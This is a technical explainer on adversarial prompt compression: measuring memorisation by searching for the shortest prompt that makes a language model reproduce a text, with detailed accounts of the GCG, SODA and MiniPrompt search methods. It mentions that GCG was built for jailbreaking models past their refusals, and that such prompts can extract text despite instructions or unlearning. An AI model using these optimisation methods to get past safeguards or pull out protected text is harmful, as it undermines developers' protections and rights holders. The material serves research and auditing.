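# Adversarial prompt compression: finding the shortest prompt that makes a language model produce a given text

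## What does it mean to compress a text into a prompt?

Adversarial prompt compression is the search for the shortest prompt that makes a language model write out a particular text word for word, without changing the model. The prompt need not be a sensible request, and the shortest ones found by computer search are often strings of word fragments that no person would type. The word "adversarial" comes from the study of inputs designed to make a model behave as the designer chooses. "Compression" refers to the case where the prompt is shorter than the text, so that the prompt and model work somewhat like a compressed file and the program that unpacks it.

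*Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (Schwarzschild, Feng et al., NeurIPS 2024) gives the standard example of compressing a text into a prompt. It reports that the four-token prompt "urgesTOBE quote!" makes a model produce the twelve-token line "To be or not to be, that is the question."

### Tokens, probabilities and loss

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text such as words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of usually tens of thousands of tokens. Hamlet's line has ten words, a comma and a full stop, which makes twelve tokens. But words and punctuation marks don't always match tokens one to one. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) count 17 tokens in hockey player Wayne Gretzky's nine-word saying "You miss 100% of the shots you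 don't take". All lengths from here on are in tokens, so the same sentence can have different lengths for models with different vocabularies.

Given some tokens, the model computes for every entry in its vocabulary the probability that this entry comes next. After "To be or not to", for instance, it might give "be" a probability of 0.97 and spread the remaining 0.03 over everything else. (The figures in this and the next few examples are made up for illustration.) The probability of a longer text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the prompt and all the earlier tokens in view:

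$$q(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the text, $|y|$ is its length, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before position $t$. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the model produces both with probability 0.45.

Generating text from these probabilities requires a rule for choosing each token. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, appends it and repeats. If "be" has probability 0.4 and the next most probable token has 0.3, greedy decoding always picks "be". The same prompt then always produces the same text, at least in exact arithmetic, so whether a prompt produces a given text has a yes-or-no answer.

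That answer can depend on small changes to the prompt. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) reports that, under greedy decoding, GPT-2 correctly produces the first 25 digits of pi when prompted with "3.14159" and 799 digits when prompted with "pi is 3.14159". Testing only the first prompt would badly underestimate how much of pi the model can reproduce.

A yes-or-no answer is a poor guide for a search, though, because a prompt that gets eleven tokens out of twelve right fails just as a random prompt does. Searches therefore use a graded score, the cross-entropy loss of the target (the target being the exact text that the prompt must make the model produce):

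$$L(y \mid x) = -\frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \ln q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If every token of the target has probability 0.9, the average loss per token is $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.105. At probability 0.5 it is about 0.693, and at probability 1 it is zero. The loss is computed by teacher forcing, which means giving the model the correct earlier tokens at each position, whether or not it would have generated them.

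A prompt with a low loss usually makes greedy decoding produce the target, but not always. Suppose a prompt gives each token of a twelve-token target a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding produces the target, whose total probability is $0.9^{12}$, about 0.28, and the loss is 0.105 per token. Another prompt has the same loss if it makes eleven of the tokens practically certain and gives the remaining one a probability of 0.28, but greedy decoding fails if a different token has a probability of 0.5 at that position. The loss guarantees the correct output only when it is low enough that the whole target has a probability above one half, because each of its tokens must then also be above one half and no other token can be more likely. For twelve tokens, that means a loss below roughly 0.058.

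### The minimal prompt and the compression ratio

Write $M(x)$ for the text that model $M$ produces from prompt $x$ under greedy decoding. The minimal prompt for a target $y$, written $x^*$, is the shortest $x$ for which $M(x) = y$. Schwarzschild and colleagues define the adversarial compression ratio, or ACR, as the length of the target divided by the length of its minimal prompt:

$$\mathrm{ACR}(M, y) = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|}, \qquad x^* = \arg\min_x |x| \ \text{ such that } \ M(x) = y$$

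For Hamlet's line the ratio is 12/4, or 3. The same paper compares it with a 26-token passage that begins "The power of light struck him soon after he left". The best prompt for that passage had 45 tokens, so its ratio is about 0.58. A target counts as compressible if its ratio is above 1, which is true of Hamlet's line but not of the other passage. The prompt must reproduce the target exactly, so one that gets every word right but misses a comma does not count.

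Without a limit on length, the task is trivial, because one can paste any text into a prompt and ask the model to repeat it. A capable model can do this even if the text was not in its training data. Such a prompt contains the whole target plus an instruction, so it is longer than the target and its compression ratio is below 1. A prompt within the limit can still include a few of the target's words, as the "TOBE" in the example does.

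The minimal prompt is, for practical purposes, impossible to compute. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $6 \times 10^{18}$ four-token prompts, too many to try. A search can find a prompt that works, but the length of that prompt is only an upper bound on the length of the shortest one. The four-token prompt is enough to show that the ratio for Hamlet's line is at least 3 for that model, but we can't tell from the 45-token prompt whether the other passage needs that many tokens or the search missed a shorter prompt.

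### What people want such prompts for

Most of the interest comes from the question of what a model has memorised. Cooper and colleagues loosely describe a training text as memorised when the model gives it an unusually high probability, which indicates that the model encodes information about the text. The probability has to be higher than the text's general predictability would explain, because a model can correctly continue a list of consecutive numbers without having seen that particular list in training.

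The usual test for memorization is to give the model the start of a training text and check whether it continues the text exactly. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, illustrate this with a made-up phone number. If the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789", and the model greedily continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number passes the test. In their experiments, the model had to reproduce 50 tokens, about 25 words. To estimate how many texts could be completed just because they were predictable, they gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on other data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the samples, mostly number sequences, repetitions and stock phrases, compared with 40% for a model of similar size that was trained on the texts.

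They also found that the score depends on how much of the text the tester provides. A model with 6 billion parameters completed 33% of the samples when given 50 tokens of preceding text and 65% when given 450. Some memorised text therefore appears only when the prompt is long and specific enough. The samples deliberately included many texts that recur often in the training data, so these percentages don't apply to the training data as a whole.

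Schwarzschild and colleagues also object that the completion test counts a completion as a failure even when it is the model's close second choice, and that the tester must decide how long the lead-in and the continuation should be. The test is also easy to evade. When they added an instruction to abstain from famous quotes, the chat model Llama-2-7B-chat did not produce one, although its weights had not changed. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) likewise calls the greedy version of the test potentially brittle, since a continuation can have high probability without being the one that greedy decoding picks. This last objection partly applies to the ACR too, because its definition also relies on greedy decoding. But the ACR allows any prompt, so a search can look for one that makes the second choice the first, whereas the completion test uses only one lead-in.

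Even so, Cooper and colleagues describe the completion test as the standard metric in research and in the reports companies publish with new models.

A related use is auditing the removal of content. A copyright holder or a private person may want certain text out of a model, and retraining from scratch is very expensive, so developers turn to unlearning: they alter the model, or its instructions, so that it no longer produces the text. Whether the text has gone or merely become harder to reach is difficult to tell from ordinary questions. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, train a model so that whatever is peculiar to one source collects in a set of neurons that they can later switch off. They report that, with the Harry Potter books removed in this way, the model resists adversarial extraction. (Pratyush Maini is also an author of the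 ACR paper.)

Lawyers are also interested in memorisation, and Cooper and colleagues note that courts now frequently see papers on it. In *Rethinking LLM memorization*, a plain-language account of the measure, Schwarzschild (2024) expects it to serve in court as one piece of evidence among others and does not claim it could decide a case.

Other researchers focus more on how far a model's input controls its output than on what the model has stored. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) borrow a term from control theory and call an output reachable if some input makes the model produce it. They placed up to ten optimised tokens before passages from Wikipedia articles and tried to control the single token that followed. The article's actual next token was reachable at least 97% of the time. Four tokens or fewer were sometimes enough to turn one of the least likely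 next tokens into the most likely. A full quotation is a much harder target than one token, but the result is a reason not to read too much into any single output that a clever prompt produces.

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) finds that control over generative models is "surprisingly fragile". This seems to conflict with the finding of Bhargava and colleagues, but the two are compatible. Cheng and colleagues sampled inputs and measured general properties of the replies, whereas Bhargava and colleagues searched for the one input that works. Such an input can exist even if ordinary variation in prompting would almost never find it.

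### Other things that go by the name of compression

People who run language models commercially use "prompt compression" in a different sense, to mean shortening a long prompt so that the model answers faster and at lower cost. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) describes it as shortening or summarising the text itself. This kind of compression starts from an existing prompt, such as a long document with a question attached, and has to preserve its meaning. It doesn't have to produce a fixed output, so success is a matter of degree. *Beyond Compressing Everything* (2026), for example, reports answers up to 4.8 times faster when the context shrinks by a factor of 64, and judges its method by how much of the evidence relevant to the question remains. Adversarial prompt compression has no original prompt whose meaning must be preserved. Still, the cost-saving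 work gave Schwarzschild and colleagues reason to expect that short, odd prompts could replace long natural ones.

A language model can also serve as an ordinary file compressor. Delétang and colleagues showed in 2023 how to turn its next-token probabilities into a code in which predictable text takes up few bits. This works for any fluent prose, including prose the model has never seen. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore reject it as a measure of memorisation, because it would tend to separate conventional from unconventional writing.

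### Where the method comes from

Researchers first developed the search technique for other purposes. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) set out to fool text classifiers with tiny edits, using gradients (the rates at which the loss changes as the input changes) to estimate which character swap would increase the loss most. In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P changed the classification of a news story about Soweto from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", at 95%. AutoPrompt, by Shin and colleagues, then used gradient-guided swaps to write prompts that improve a model's performance on factual questions and sentiment analysis. As Bhargava and colleagues recount, Zou and colleagues extended that method in 2023 into Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which changes a prompt one token at a time. They built it for jailbreaking, which means getting models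 to produce material that their developers had trained them to refuse. In 2024, Schwarzschild and colleagues used GCG to search for the shortest prompt that would produce a known text, such as a famous quotation.

Gradient search requires access to the model's weights, the numbers set by training, because it computes how the loss responds to a change in the input by running the calculation backwards through the whole network. A chat window doesn't provide that access. The published experiments therefore use models with freely available weights, mainly the Pythia family and Llama 2, and Schwarzschild and colleagues list the leading commercial models among the things they could not test.

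## How does gradient search find a prompt of a fixed length?

Looking for a minimal prompt takes two nested searches. The outer search, MiniPrompt, sets the number of tokens, and the inner search looks for a prompt of exactly that length that makes the model produce the target text. Schwarzschild and colleagues use Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) for the inner search. GCG swaps tokens but never adds or removes any, so the prompt's length stays fixed. Cooper and colleagues reran the procedure on Llama 2 13B in 2026.

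### Why ordinary gradient descent fails on tokens

Developers train neural networks by gradient descent. They compute how the loss responds to a small change in each weight, move every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat. This works because a weight can take any value. Tokens can't be adjusted in small steps like this because they are entries in a fixed list, with nothing between entry 318 and entry 319.

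The model first looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers (768 of them in the smallest GPT-2) that represents the token in all later calculations. One could run gradient descent on the prompt's embeddings and keep the model's weights fixed. This would produce vectors with a low loss, but they would almost never match the embeddings of real tokens. Replacing each vector with the nearest real embedding gives a usable prompt but can sharply increase the loss. For example, the loss may be low halfway between the embeddings of "king" and "cabbage" but high at both.

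A prompt left as free vectors is called a soft prompt. It doesn't help here because the adversarial compression ratio counts tokens. GCG instead works with real tokens throughout and uses gradients only to choose which replacements to try.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

Computing a gradient for tokens requires representing them in a form that allows small changes. This is usually a one-hot vector, which has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, with 1 for the chosen token and 0 for all others. Multiplying this vector by the embedding matrix, which has one row per token, gives the chosen token's embedding. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) explains that looking up the row directly gives the same result, but only the multiplication has a derivative.

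The loss is then a function of the entries in the one-hot vectors, which can take values that no real prompt has, such as 0.99 for "king" and 0.01 for "cabbage". Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector at position $i$, with one entry per vocabulary token. The entry $g_{i,b}$ is the rate at which the loss changes as one mixes a little of token $b$ into position $i$. If it is negative, the loss falls.

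Now suppose position $i$ holds token $a$, and the search considers putting $b$ there. The one-hot vector changes from $e_a$ to $e_b$. A first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the loss as a straight line from the current point, gives

$$L(y \mid x_{i \to b}) - L(y \mid x) \approx (e_b - e_a) \cdot g_i = g_{i,b} - g_{i,a}$$

where $x_{i \to b}$ is the prompt with $b$ at position $i$. If the gradient entry is −0.2 for the current token and −0.9 for the replacement, the estimated change in the loss is −0.7.

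*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) writes the same estimate with embeddings in place of one-hot vectors. To see that the two agree, let $w_a$ and $w_b$ be the embeddings of the two tokens and $h_i$ the gradient with respect to the embedding at position $i$. By the chain rule, $g_{i,b} = w_b \cdot h_i$ for every token $b$, so

$$g_{i,b} - g_{i,a} = (w_b - w_a) \cdot h_i$$

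One-hot gradients and embedding gradients give the same estimate for any given token swap, although *GlitchMiner* (2024), a paper on finding tokens that models handle badly, distinguishes search methods by which of the two they use.

The estimate takes little compute because one backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every position and every vocabulary entry. With four positions and 50,000 tokens, that is about 200,000 estimated swaps. Measuring each of them directly would take about 200,000 runs of the model.

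### The steps of the search

GCG combines these cheap estimates with a smaller number of exact measurements:

1. Fill the $n$ positions of the prompt with tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary.
2. Compute the loss of the target given this prompt.
3. Run the calculation backwards to get the gradient $g_i$ for each position.
4. For each position, make a shortlist of the $k$ tokens with the most negative gradient entries.
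5. Make $B$ copies of the prompt. In each copy, pick one position at random and replace its token with a random one from that position's shortlist.
6. Run the model on every copy and compute its actual loss.
7. Take the copy with the lowest loss as the new prompt, and go back to step 2.

The shortlists depend only on $g_{i,b}$, because the current token's entry $g_{i,a}$ is the same for every replacement at a position and doesn't affect their order. The algorithm is called "coordinate" because it changes one position at a time, and "greedy" because it takes the best candidate at each step without looking further ahead. This sense of "greedy" is unrelated to greedy decoding.

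Schwarzschild and colleagues stop the search when the model produces the target exactly under greedy decoding, or after a set number of steps, which is 200 for the five-token prompt they begin with. The other settings vary between studies. In *GPT, But Backwards* (2025), Skapars, Manino and colleagues use shortlists of 128 tokens and test 700 candidates per step for 700 steps, or about 490,000 runs of the model for one search.

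In Schwarzschild and colleagues' pseudocode for the algorithm, the best candidate replaces the current prompt even if the candidate has a higher loss. Skapars and colleagues' version accepts a candidate only if it lowers the loss.

The search can also keep part of the prompt fixed. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the original form of GCG as optimising a suffix that follows a fixed prompt. Similarly, because chat models expect an instruction, Schwarzschild and colleagues kept "Give me a famous quote." fixed and searched only for the tokens after it. With the two tokens "Iron imper" added, Llama-2-7B-chat answered with a saying that begins "Imperfection is beauty".

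### A worked example

Take a toy model with a vocabulary of four tokens, A, B, C and D, and a prompt of two tokens. There are only sixteen possible prompts, so one can write down the loss of the target for all of them. (The figures are invented.)

| First token | Second token A | Second token B | Second token C | Second token D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| B | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
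| C | 0.05 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| D | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The prompt C A has a loss of 0.05, low enough to guarantee that greedy decoding produces a twelve-token target. In a real search, this table isn't available, and GCG computes losses only for the prompts it tries.

Suppose the random start is A B, with a loss of 2.0. The backward pass gives the entries −0.2, −0.5, −1.3 and −0.9 for A, B, C and D at the first position, and 0.4, 0.1, −0.3 and −0.1 at the second. Replacing the first token with C should therefore change the loss by −1.3 − (−0.2) = −1.1 and bring it down to 0.9. The same sum for all six possible swaps gives these estimates:

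| New prompt | Estimated loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|
| B B | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| C B | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| D B | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| A A | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| A C | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| A D | 1.8 | 1.9 |

Five of the six estimates are close, but the one for the swap that looks best, C B, is badly wrong. HotFlip, the 2017 method for fooling text classifiers, chooses swaps by the estimate alone, so a HotFlip-style search would move to C B and increase the loss. GCG with shortlists of two tokens per position would shortlist C and D at both positions. If it draws all four candidates and computes their true losses, it gets 2.4, 1.1, 1.5 and 1.9, and moves to D B, which has the lowest.

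### Why the estimate can shortlist but not choose

The estimate fails for C B because a swap is a large step. A gradient describes the effect of mixing in a very small amount of a token, but a swap replaces the old token completely. The loss curves along the way, and the straight-line approximation ignores that curve. *GlitchMiner* likewise notes that the approximation is most accurate near the current token's embedding and becomes unreliable for tokens whose embeddings are far away.

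Cardoso and colleagues measured how informative the gradient estimate is. They were searching for prompts that strongly activate particular features inside the model Gemma 2 2B. This is a different task from producing a given text, but it uses the same kind of gradient. They took prompts from earlier searches, generated new swaps from the top 1,024 tokens in the gradient ranking, and recorded which ones helped. Tokens near the top of this shortlist were hardly more likely to help than those near the bottom. But when they did help, the improvement was much larger, so the top ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain.

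The gradient ranking also missed good tokens. When Cardoso and colleagues took replacements from the model's own predictions instead, a noticeable number of the helpful ones had very poor gradient ranks. Most of these were punctuation and formatting tokens.

A ranking this noisy can still save a lot of work. Suppose 100 of the 200,000 possible swaps in a four-token prompt would lower the loss. A batch of 700 candidates drawn from the whole vocabulary has about a 30% chance of containing at least one of them. Now suppose the shortlists hold 512 swaps in total, including only ten of the 100 good ones. A batch of 700 drawn from the shortlists is practically certain to contain a good swap, and running the forward passes will reveal which one it is.

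### Searching without gradients

Random search leaves out the backward pass and the shortlists. It still makes $B$ copies of the prompt, changes one random position in each, and keeps the copy with the lowest loss, but it draws the replacement from the whole vocabulary. In the toy example, it would choose among all six swaps. It needs the probability the model gives the target, but not the model's weights.

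Schwarzschild and colleagues used random search to check whether GCG had biased their results. GCG depends on gradients, which might be more informative for some kinds of text than for others. If they were more informative for famous quotations than for news stories, for example, GCG would find shorter prompts for the quotations for reasons unrelated to memorisation. So the team repeated its experiment on the model Pythia-1.4B with random search, using famous quotations, Wikipedia sentences, news sentences published after the model's training, and strings of random tokens. Random search did slightly worse at finding short prompts, but the pattern across the four kinds of text was the same.

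This makes it unlikely that the pattern comes from the gradients, but it doesn't rule out biases that the two methods share. Both start from random tokens, change one token at a time and compare candidates using the same loss. If a text's short prompts are hard to reach by single-token swaps, the text would appear incompressible with either method.

### How the search gets stuck

The toy example contains such a case. After its first step, the search is at D B, with a loss of 1.1. All six single swaps from there raise the loss, and the best of them, D D, has a loss of 1.2. C A differs from D B in both tokens, so a search that changes one token at a time has to pass through a worse prompt to reach it. If the search accepts only improvements, it will stay at D B.

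Real optimised prompts probably have many such traps, because their tokens depend on each other. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) tested whether these prompts consist of a few important tokens and a lot of filler, by replacing each token in turn with a marker for "unknown" and measuring how far the model's output probabilities shifted. The shift was generally greater for optimised prompts than for natural ones, and in the Pythia, Vicuna and Phi-2 models nearly all the optimised tokens affected the output. When tokens depend on each other this closely, changing any one of them usually makes the prompt worse, even if a better combination exists.

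A search that always moves to the best candidate, even one worse than the current prompt, can leave a prompt that no single swap improves. But it may return to that prompt on the next step. Suppose the search tries all six swaps at every step. From D B, with a loss of 1.1, it moves to D D, with a loss of 1.2. The best swap from D D leads back to D B, so the search alternates between the two until its budget runs out, which is called a self-loop.

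Short prompts are especially prone to self-loops because the search draws nearly the same candidates whenever it returns to a prompt, and so makes the same choice again. Skapars and colleagues use a shortlist of 128 tokens for each position and a batch of 700 random draws. With two positions, there are 256 possible swaps, and a batch includes any given one about 94% of the time. With twenty positions, there are 2,560, and a batch includes any given one only about 24% of the time, so the randomness of the draw is usually enough to send the search somewhere new.

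In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied reward models, which score answers and help to train chatbots. They used GCG to look for answers with extremely high or low scores, and report that the original algorithm was prone to self-loops for sequences of two to five tokens. They therefore adopted the changes proposed in *Faster-GCG* (2024), which they found especially important at these lengths.

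*Mask-GCG* (2025) names two of those changes. One is a regularisation term based on the distance between tokens, which makes sense if the gradient estimate is least reliable for distant tokens. The other is sampling from the shortlist greedily instead of randomly. A search can also avoid loops by keeping a record of the prompts it has visited and not returning to them. In the toy example, a search at D D that can't go back to D B moves to D A, at 1.3. From there, one swap leads to C A.

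Self-loops matter for measuring compression because the most compressible quotations have prompts of two to five tokens, such as the four-token prompt for Hamlet's line. If a search loops until its budget runs out, it finds no prompt of that length, and the text seems less compressible than it is.

A search can also escape a trap by changing several tokens at once. *Mask-GCG* mentions I-GCG, a variant by Jia and colleagues that does this and also varies the wording of the target. Skapars and colleagues left such variants out of their comparison as specific to jailbreaking. That is a fair objection to varying the target, since adversarial compression has exactly one, but changing several tokens at once could help with any target.

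### Searching through mixtures of tokens

Skapars and colleagues' method, Sparse One-hot Discrete Adam (SODA), returns to gradient descent but handles the rounding problem differently. Each position of the prompt holds a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary. The weights at each position add up to 1 and start out equal. At every step, SODA moves the weights at all positions slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It then takes the token with the largest weight at each position and tests whether the prompt made of these tokens produces the desired output. If so, it stops.

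SODA makes many small moves, for which a gradient is accurate, whereas GCG makes a few large ones. To keep the mixtures from settling too early, SODA shrinks the numbers that determine the weights towards zero at each step and periodically clears the optimiser's record of past gradients. It restarts from random values every 1,500 steps.

These additions account for most of the method's success. In one test, the full method reached 79.5%, but without any of the additions the mixtures reached only 23.4%, no better than plain gradient descent on embeddings (24.6%). Removing the shrinkage alone lowered the full method's score to 20%.

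In that test, each method tried to recover the exact prompt that had led to a given output, using the model's scores for every vocabulary entry at one output position. The prompts were one to ten random tokens long, and the model was TinyStories-33M, which is very small. With similar computing time, GCG recovered 11.8% of the prompts, fewer than even the plain search over embeddings.

The advantage nearly disappears when the search has only text, as in adversarial compression. Given 25 tokens of output text and no scores, SODA recovered 3.6% of the prompts and GCG 1.7%. PEZ, which also adjusts free vectors but computes its gradients at the nearest real tokens, recovered 0.9%.

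Even the text-only figures don't show which algorithm is better for compression, because Skapars and colleagues count a prompt as correct only if it is the original. For compression, any prompt of the same length that produces the target is equally good.

A failed search at a given length is weak evidence that no prompt of that length exists. *GPT, But Backwards* reports a separate test in which SODA had 1,000 steps to recover prompts of one to three tokens from ten tokens of output text. It recovered 9.1% of them. Of the prompts that it accepted because they produced the right text, 48.8% were not the original. These figures imply that SODA found a working prompt in roughly 18% of cases, although every text had one of at most three tokens. GCG might do better or worse, and 1,000 steps is a small budget for SODA, which ran for up to 100,000 in the main comparison.

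Skapars and colleagues also changed the loss for the text-only task. Cross-entropy can be low for a prompt that fails under greedy decoding, so they used the gap between the most probable token and the target's token at each position:

$$G(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \left[ \max_a q(a \mid x, y_{<t}) - q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right]$$

The gap is zero exactly when no token is more probable than the target's token at any position. The two prompts in the earlier twelve-token example have the same cross-entropy, but the one that works has a gap of zero and the one that fails has a gap of 0.22 (0.5 − 0.28). The disadvantage is that the gap doesn't reward a safety margin, so a target token that leads its rival by 0.01 scores the same as one that leads by 0.9.

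### Starting from better places

ADAPT, the method of Cardoso and colleagues, builds on GCG's swaps. It creates its starting prompts by beam search, extending several sequences one token at a time with tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and keeping the most promising sequences. It then improves these prompts through further swaps. Each step is equally likely to use a GCG swap or a swap that draws the new token from the model's own predictions, which can bring in useful tokens that the gradient ranks too low. ADAPT also divides the prompts into groups and reserves a number of places for each group, so that near-copies of one early success can't take every place.

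Cardoso and colleagues compared ADAPT with GCG on 486 internal features of Gemma 2 2B. For 70.4% of the features, ADAPT found a prompt that activated the feature more strongly than GCG's did. This doesn't show that ADAPT would find shorter prompts for quotations, because a feature can be activated to varying degrees, while a target text has to match word for word.

Their tests of GCG itself are more useful here, though they concern the same task. On a set of 50 mostly difficult features, they ran GCG several times from the same starting prompt. The strongest and weakest results typically differed by a fifth of the highest activation found in ordinary text. Text generated by the model was a better starting point than random tokens in 62% of comparisons.

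They also tried to make GCG produce more natural prompts by penalizing improbable sequences of tokens. Stronger penalties made the results worse across the whole set of features, even though keeping the search away from dead ends full of gibberish might be expected to help. This result suggests that requiring readable prompts would make short ones harder to find.

MiniPrompt starts every GCG run from random tokens. If producing a text is as sensitive to the starting tokens as activating a feature is, a second run at the same length may well succeed where the first failed.

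## How is the shortest length found, and what does it cost?

MiniPrompt, the outer search that chooses the prompt length, runs GCG once at each length it tries and never returns to a length that failed. Schwarzschild and colleagues call these choices heuristic and leave better ones to later work. The choices affect how much compute the search takes and how close its answer comes to the true minimum.

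### The rules of the length search

MiniPrompt starts with five random tokens and runs GCG on them. The next step depends on the outcome:

- If GCG finds a prompt that produces the target, MiniPrompt keeps it and tries again with one token fewer.
- If GCG uses up its steps without finding one, MiniPrompt tries again with five tokens more.
- The search ends when the next length has already been ruled out by a failure, or is no shorter than the best prompt so far.

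Each run starts from new random tokens, so it doesn't reuse the prompt that worked at the previous length. The first run gets at most 200 steps. This limit grows by 20% each time the prompt gets longer, to 240 steps at ten tokens and 288 at fifteen, because Schwarzschild and colleagues observed that GCG usually needs more steps to optimise more tokens. The limit doesn't go down when the prompt gets shorter.

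Suppose a target has 23 tokens, and the shortest prompt that GCG can find for it has 13. The search then goes as follows:

| Prompt length | Maximum steps | Result | Next length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | fails | 10 |
| 10 | 240 | fails | 15 |
| 15 | 288 | succeeds | 14 |
| 14 | 288 | succeeds | 13 |
| 13 | 288 | succeeds | 12 |
| 12 | 288 | fails | 17 |

MiniPrompt stops here because 17 tokens would be longer than the 13-token prompt it already has. The ACR is 23/13, or 1.77.

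If the search fails at ten tokens, the stopping rule also rules out every shorter length. This assumes that if a seven-token prompt works, some ten-token prompt works too. The assumption is reasonable, because there are very many ways to add three tokens and at least one will probably leave the output unchanged, but it isn't guaranteed to hold.

### One unlucky run

After a success at $n$ tokens, MiniPrompt tries $n-1$. If that fails, adding five gives $n+4$, which is longer than the prompt already found, so the search ends even if a shorter prompt exists. If the run at 14 tokens in the example had failed through bad luck, MiniPrompt would have returned the 15-token prompt and a ratio of 1.53.

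A failed run on the way up also limits how short the final prompt can be. If the first run for Hamlet's line, at five tokens, had failed, MiniPrompt would have jumped to ten and could have come down only to six, because it would have treated five as ruled out. The ratio would have been 2 at best, instead of 3.

Both kinds of bad luck make the minimal prompt look longer than it is, which lowers the measured ACR. MiniPrompt can't make a text look more compressible than it is, as long as the prompts it accepts actually produce the target.

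Small failure rates add up over a descent. Suppose GCG finds a working prompt 80% of the time when one exists. In the example, it has to succeed at 15, 14 and 13 tokens, which has a probability of $0.8^3$, or about 51%. With up to three independent runs at each length, each from different starting tokens, the chance of missing at any one length falls to 0.8%, and the chance of reaching 13 rises to about 98%. The extra runs would mostly be at lengths where no prompt exists. Tripling the number of steps allowed at 5, 10 and 12 tokens adds 1,456 steps to a search that already takes up to 1,592, which nearly doubles the maximum.

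A binary search, which halves the range of remaining lengths with each run, would take four runs in the example instead of six (12 fails, then 18, 15 and 13 succeed), and only one would fail. But a chance failure would rule out more lengths, since a failure at 18 tokens would eliminate 18 and everything shorter. Descending one token at a time loses little when a run fails by chance close to the minimum.

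### How the cost depends on prompt length

With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, an exhaustive search would have to test $V^n$ prompts of length $n$. For $V = 32{,}000$, the size of Llama 2's vocabulary, that is about $10^9$ prompts at two tokens, $3.4 \times 10^{22}$ at five and $3.7 \times 10^{58}$ at thirteen. At a million prompts per second, testing every two-token prompt would take 17 minutes, and testing every five-token prompt would take about a billion years.

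GCG considers only single-token swaps. A prompt of $n$ tokens has about $nV$ of them, which is 160,000 at five tokens and 416,000 at thirteen. The number of swaps grows linearly with length, while the number of possible prompts grows exponentially.

The cost of a single step grows more slowly still. For each of the $B$ candidates, the model reads the prompt followed by the target, so a step processes

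$$B(n + |y|)$$

tokens. With 512 candidates and a 23-token target, that is 14,336 tokens for a five-token prompt and 18,432 for a thirteen-token one. The prompt is 2.6 times as long, but the step costs only 29% more, because the target makes up most of the text. The backward pass adds little, since it runs on one prompt and not on 512.

Nobody can work out the number of steps in advance, because a longer prompt makes the search harder in one way and easier in another. Each step changes at most one token, so replacing all the random starting tokens takes at least five steps for a five-token prompt and thirteen for a thirteen-token one. A batch of 512 candidates is also spread over more positions, with about 102 candidates per position in the five-token prompt and about 39 in the thirteen-token one.

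On the other hand, a longer prompt usually gives the search more solutions to find. Adding one token multiplies the number of possible prompts by 32,000, so the number of working prompts increases unless the fraction that works falls by at least that factor.

MiniPrompt's schedule gives longer prompts more steps to allow for some of the extra difficulty, but at first the number of steps grows more slowly than the prompt. The steps per token fall from 40 at length five to 24 at length ten and 19 at length fifteen. Unless the growing number of solutions makes up for this drop, a failure at fifteen tokens is weaker evidence that no prompt of that length works than a failure at five.

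### The cost of a whole search

The six runs in the example take at most $200 + 240 + 4 \times 288 = 1{,}592$ steps. If we assume $B$ is 512, here and in later figures, this is about 815,000 forward passes. The three successful runs stop early, so they may take far fewer steps than their budgets allow. The three failed runs use their full budgets, which total 728 steps, so the real total for all six runs is between 728 and 1,592 steps.

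Under MiniPrompt's rules, the final result determines the sequence of lengths tried, so the same sum works for any target. The table below applies it to the example and to the two texts in Schwarzschild and colleagues' opening illustration, Hamlet's line and the 26-token passage about "the power of light". The step counts are calculated from the published schedule, not measured.

| Target | Shortest prompt found | Lengths tried | Steps on failed lengths | Maximum steps | Maximum forward passes |
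|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlet's line (12 tokens) | 4 | 5, 4, 3 | 200 | 600 | 307,000 |
| The worked example (23 tokens) | 13 | 5, 10, 15, 14, 13, 12 | 728 | 1,592 | 815,000 |
| "The power of light" (26 tokens) | 45 | 5, 10, 15 and so on to 45, then 44 | 4,160 | 5,020 | 2.6 million |

Incompressible texts require the most computation. The search for the "power of light" prompt fails at eight lengths before it succeeds, and each failure uses its whole budget, which keeps growing. Its steps also process more tokens, so its maximum token count is about 31 times that of the search for Hamlet's line, although it has only about eight times as many steps.

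Searching for the shortest prompt also takes many steps when a text is barely compressible. When Cooper and colleagues reran the search, the shortest prompt they found for one 23-token target had 22 tokens. On the published schedule, that result takes nine runs, with failures at 5, 10, 15, 20 and 21 tokens and successes at 25, 24, 23 and 22. Together, the runs take at most about 3,150 steps, roughly twice as many as in the worked example, whose target is the same length.

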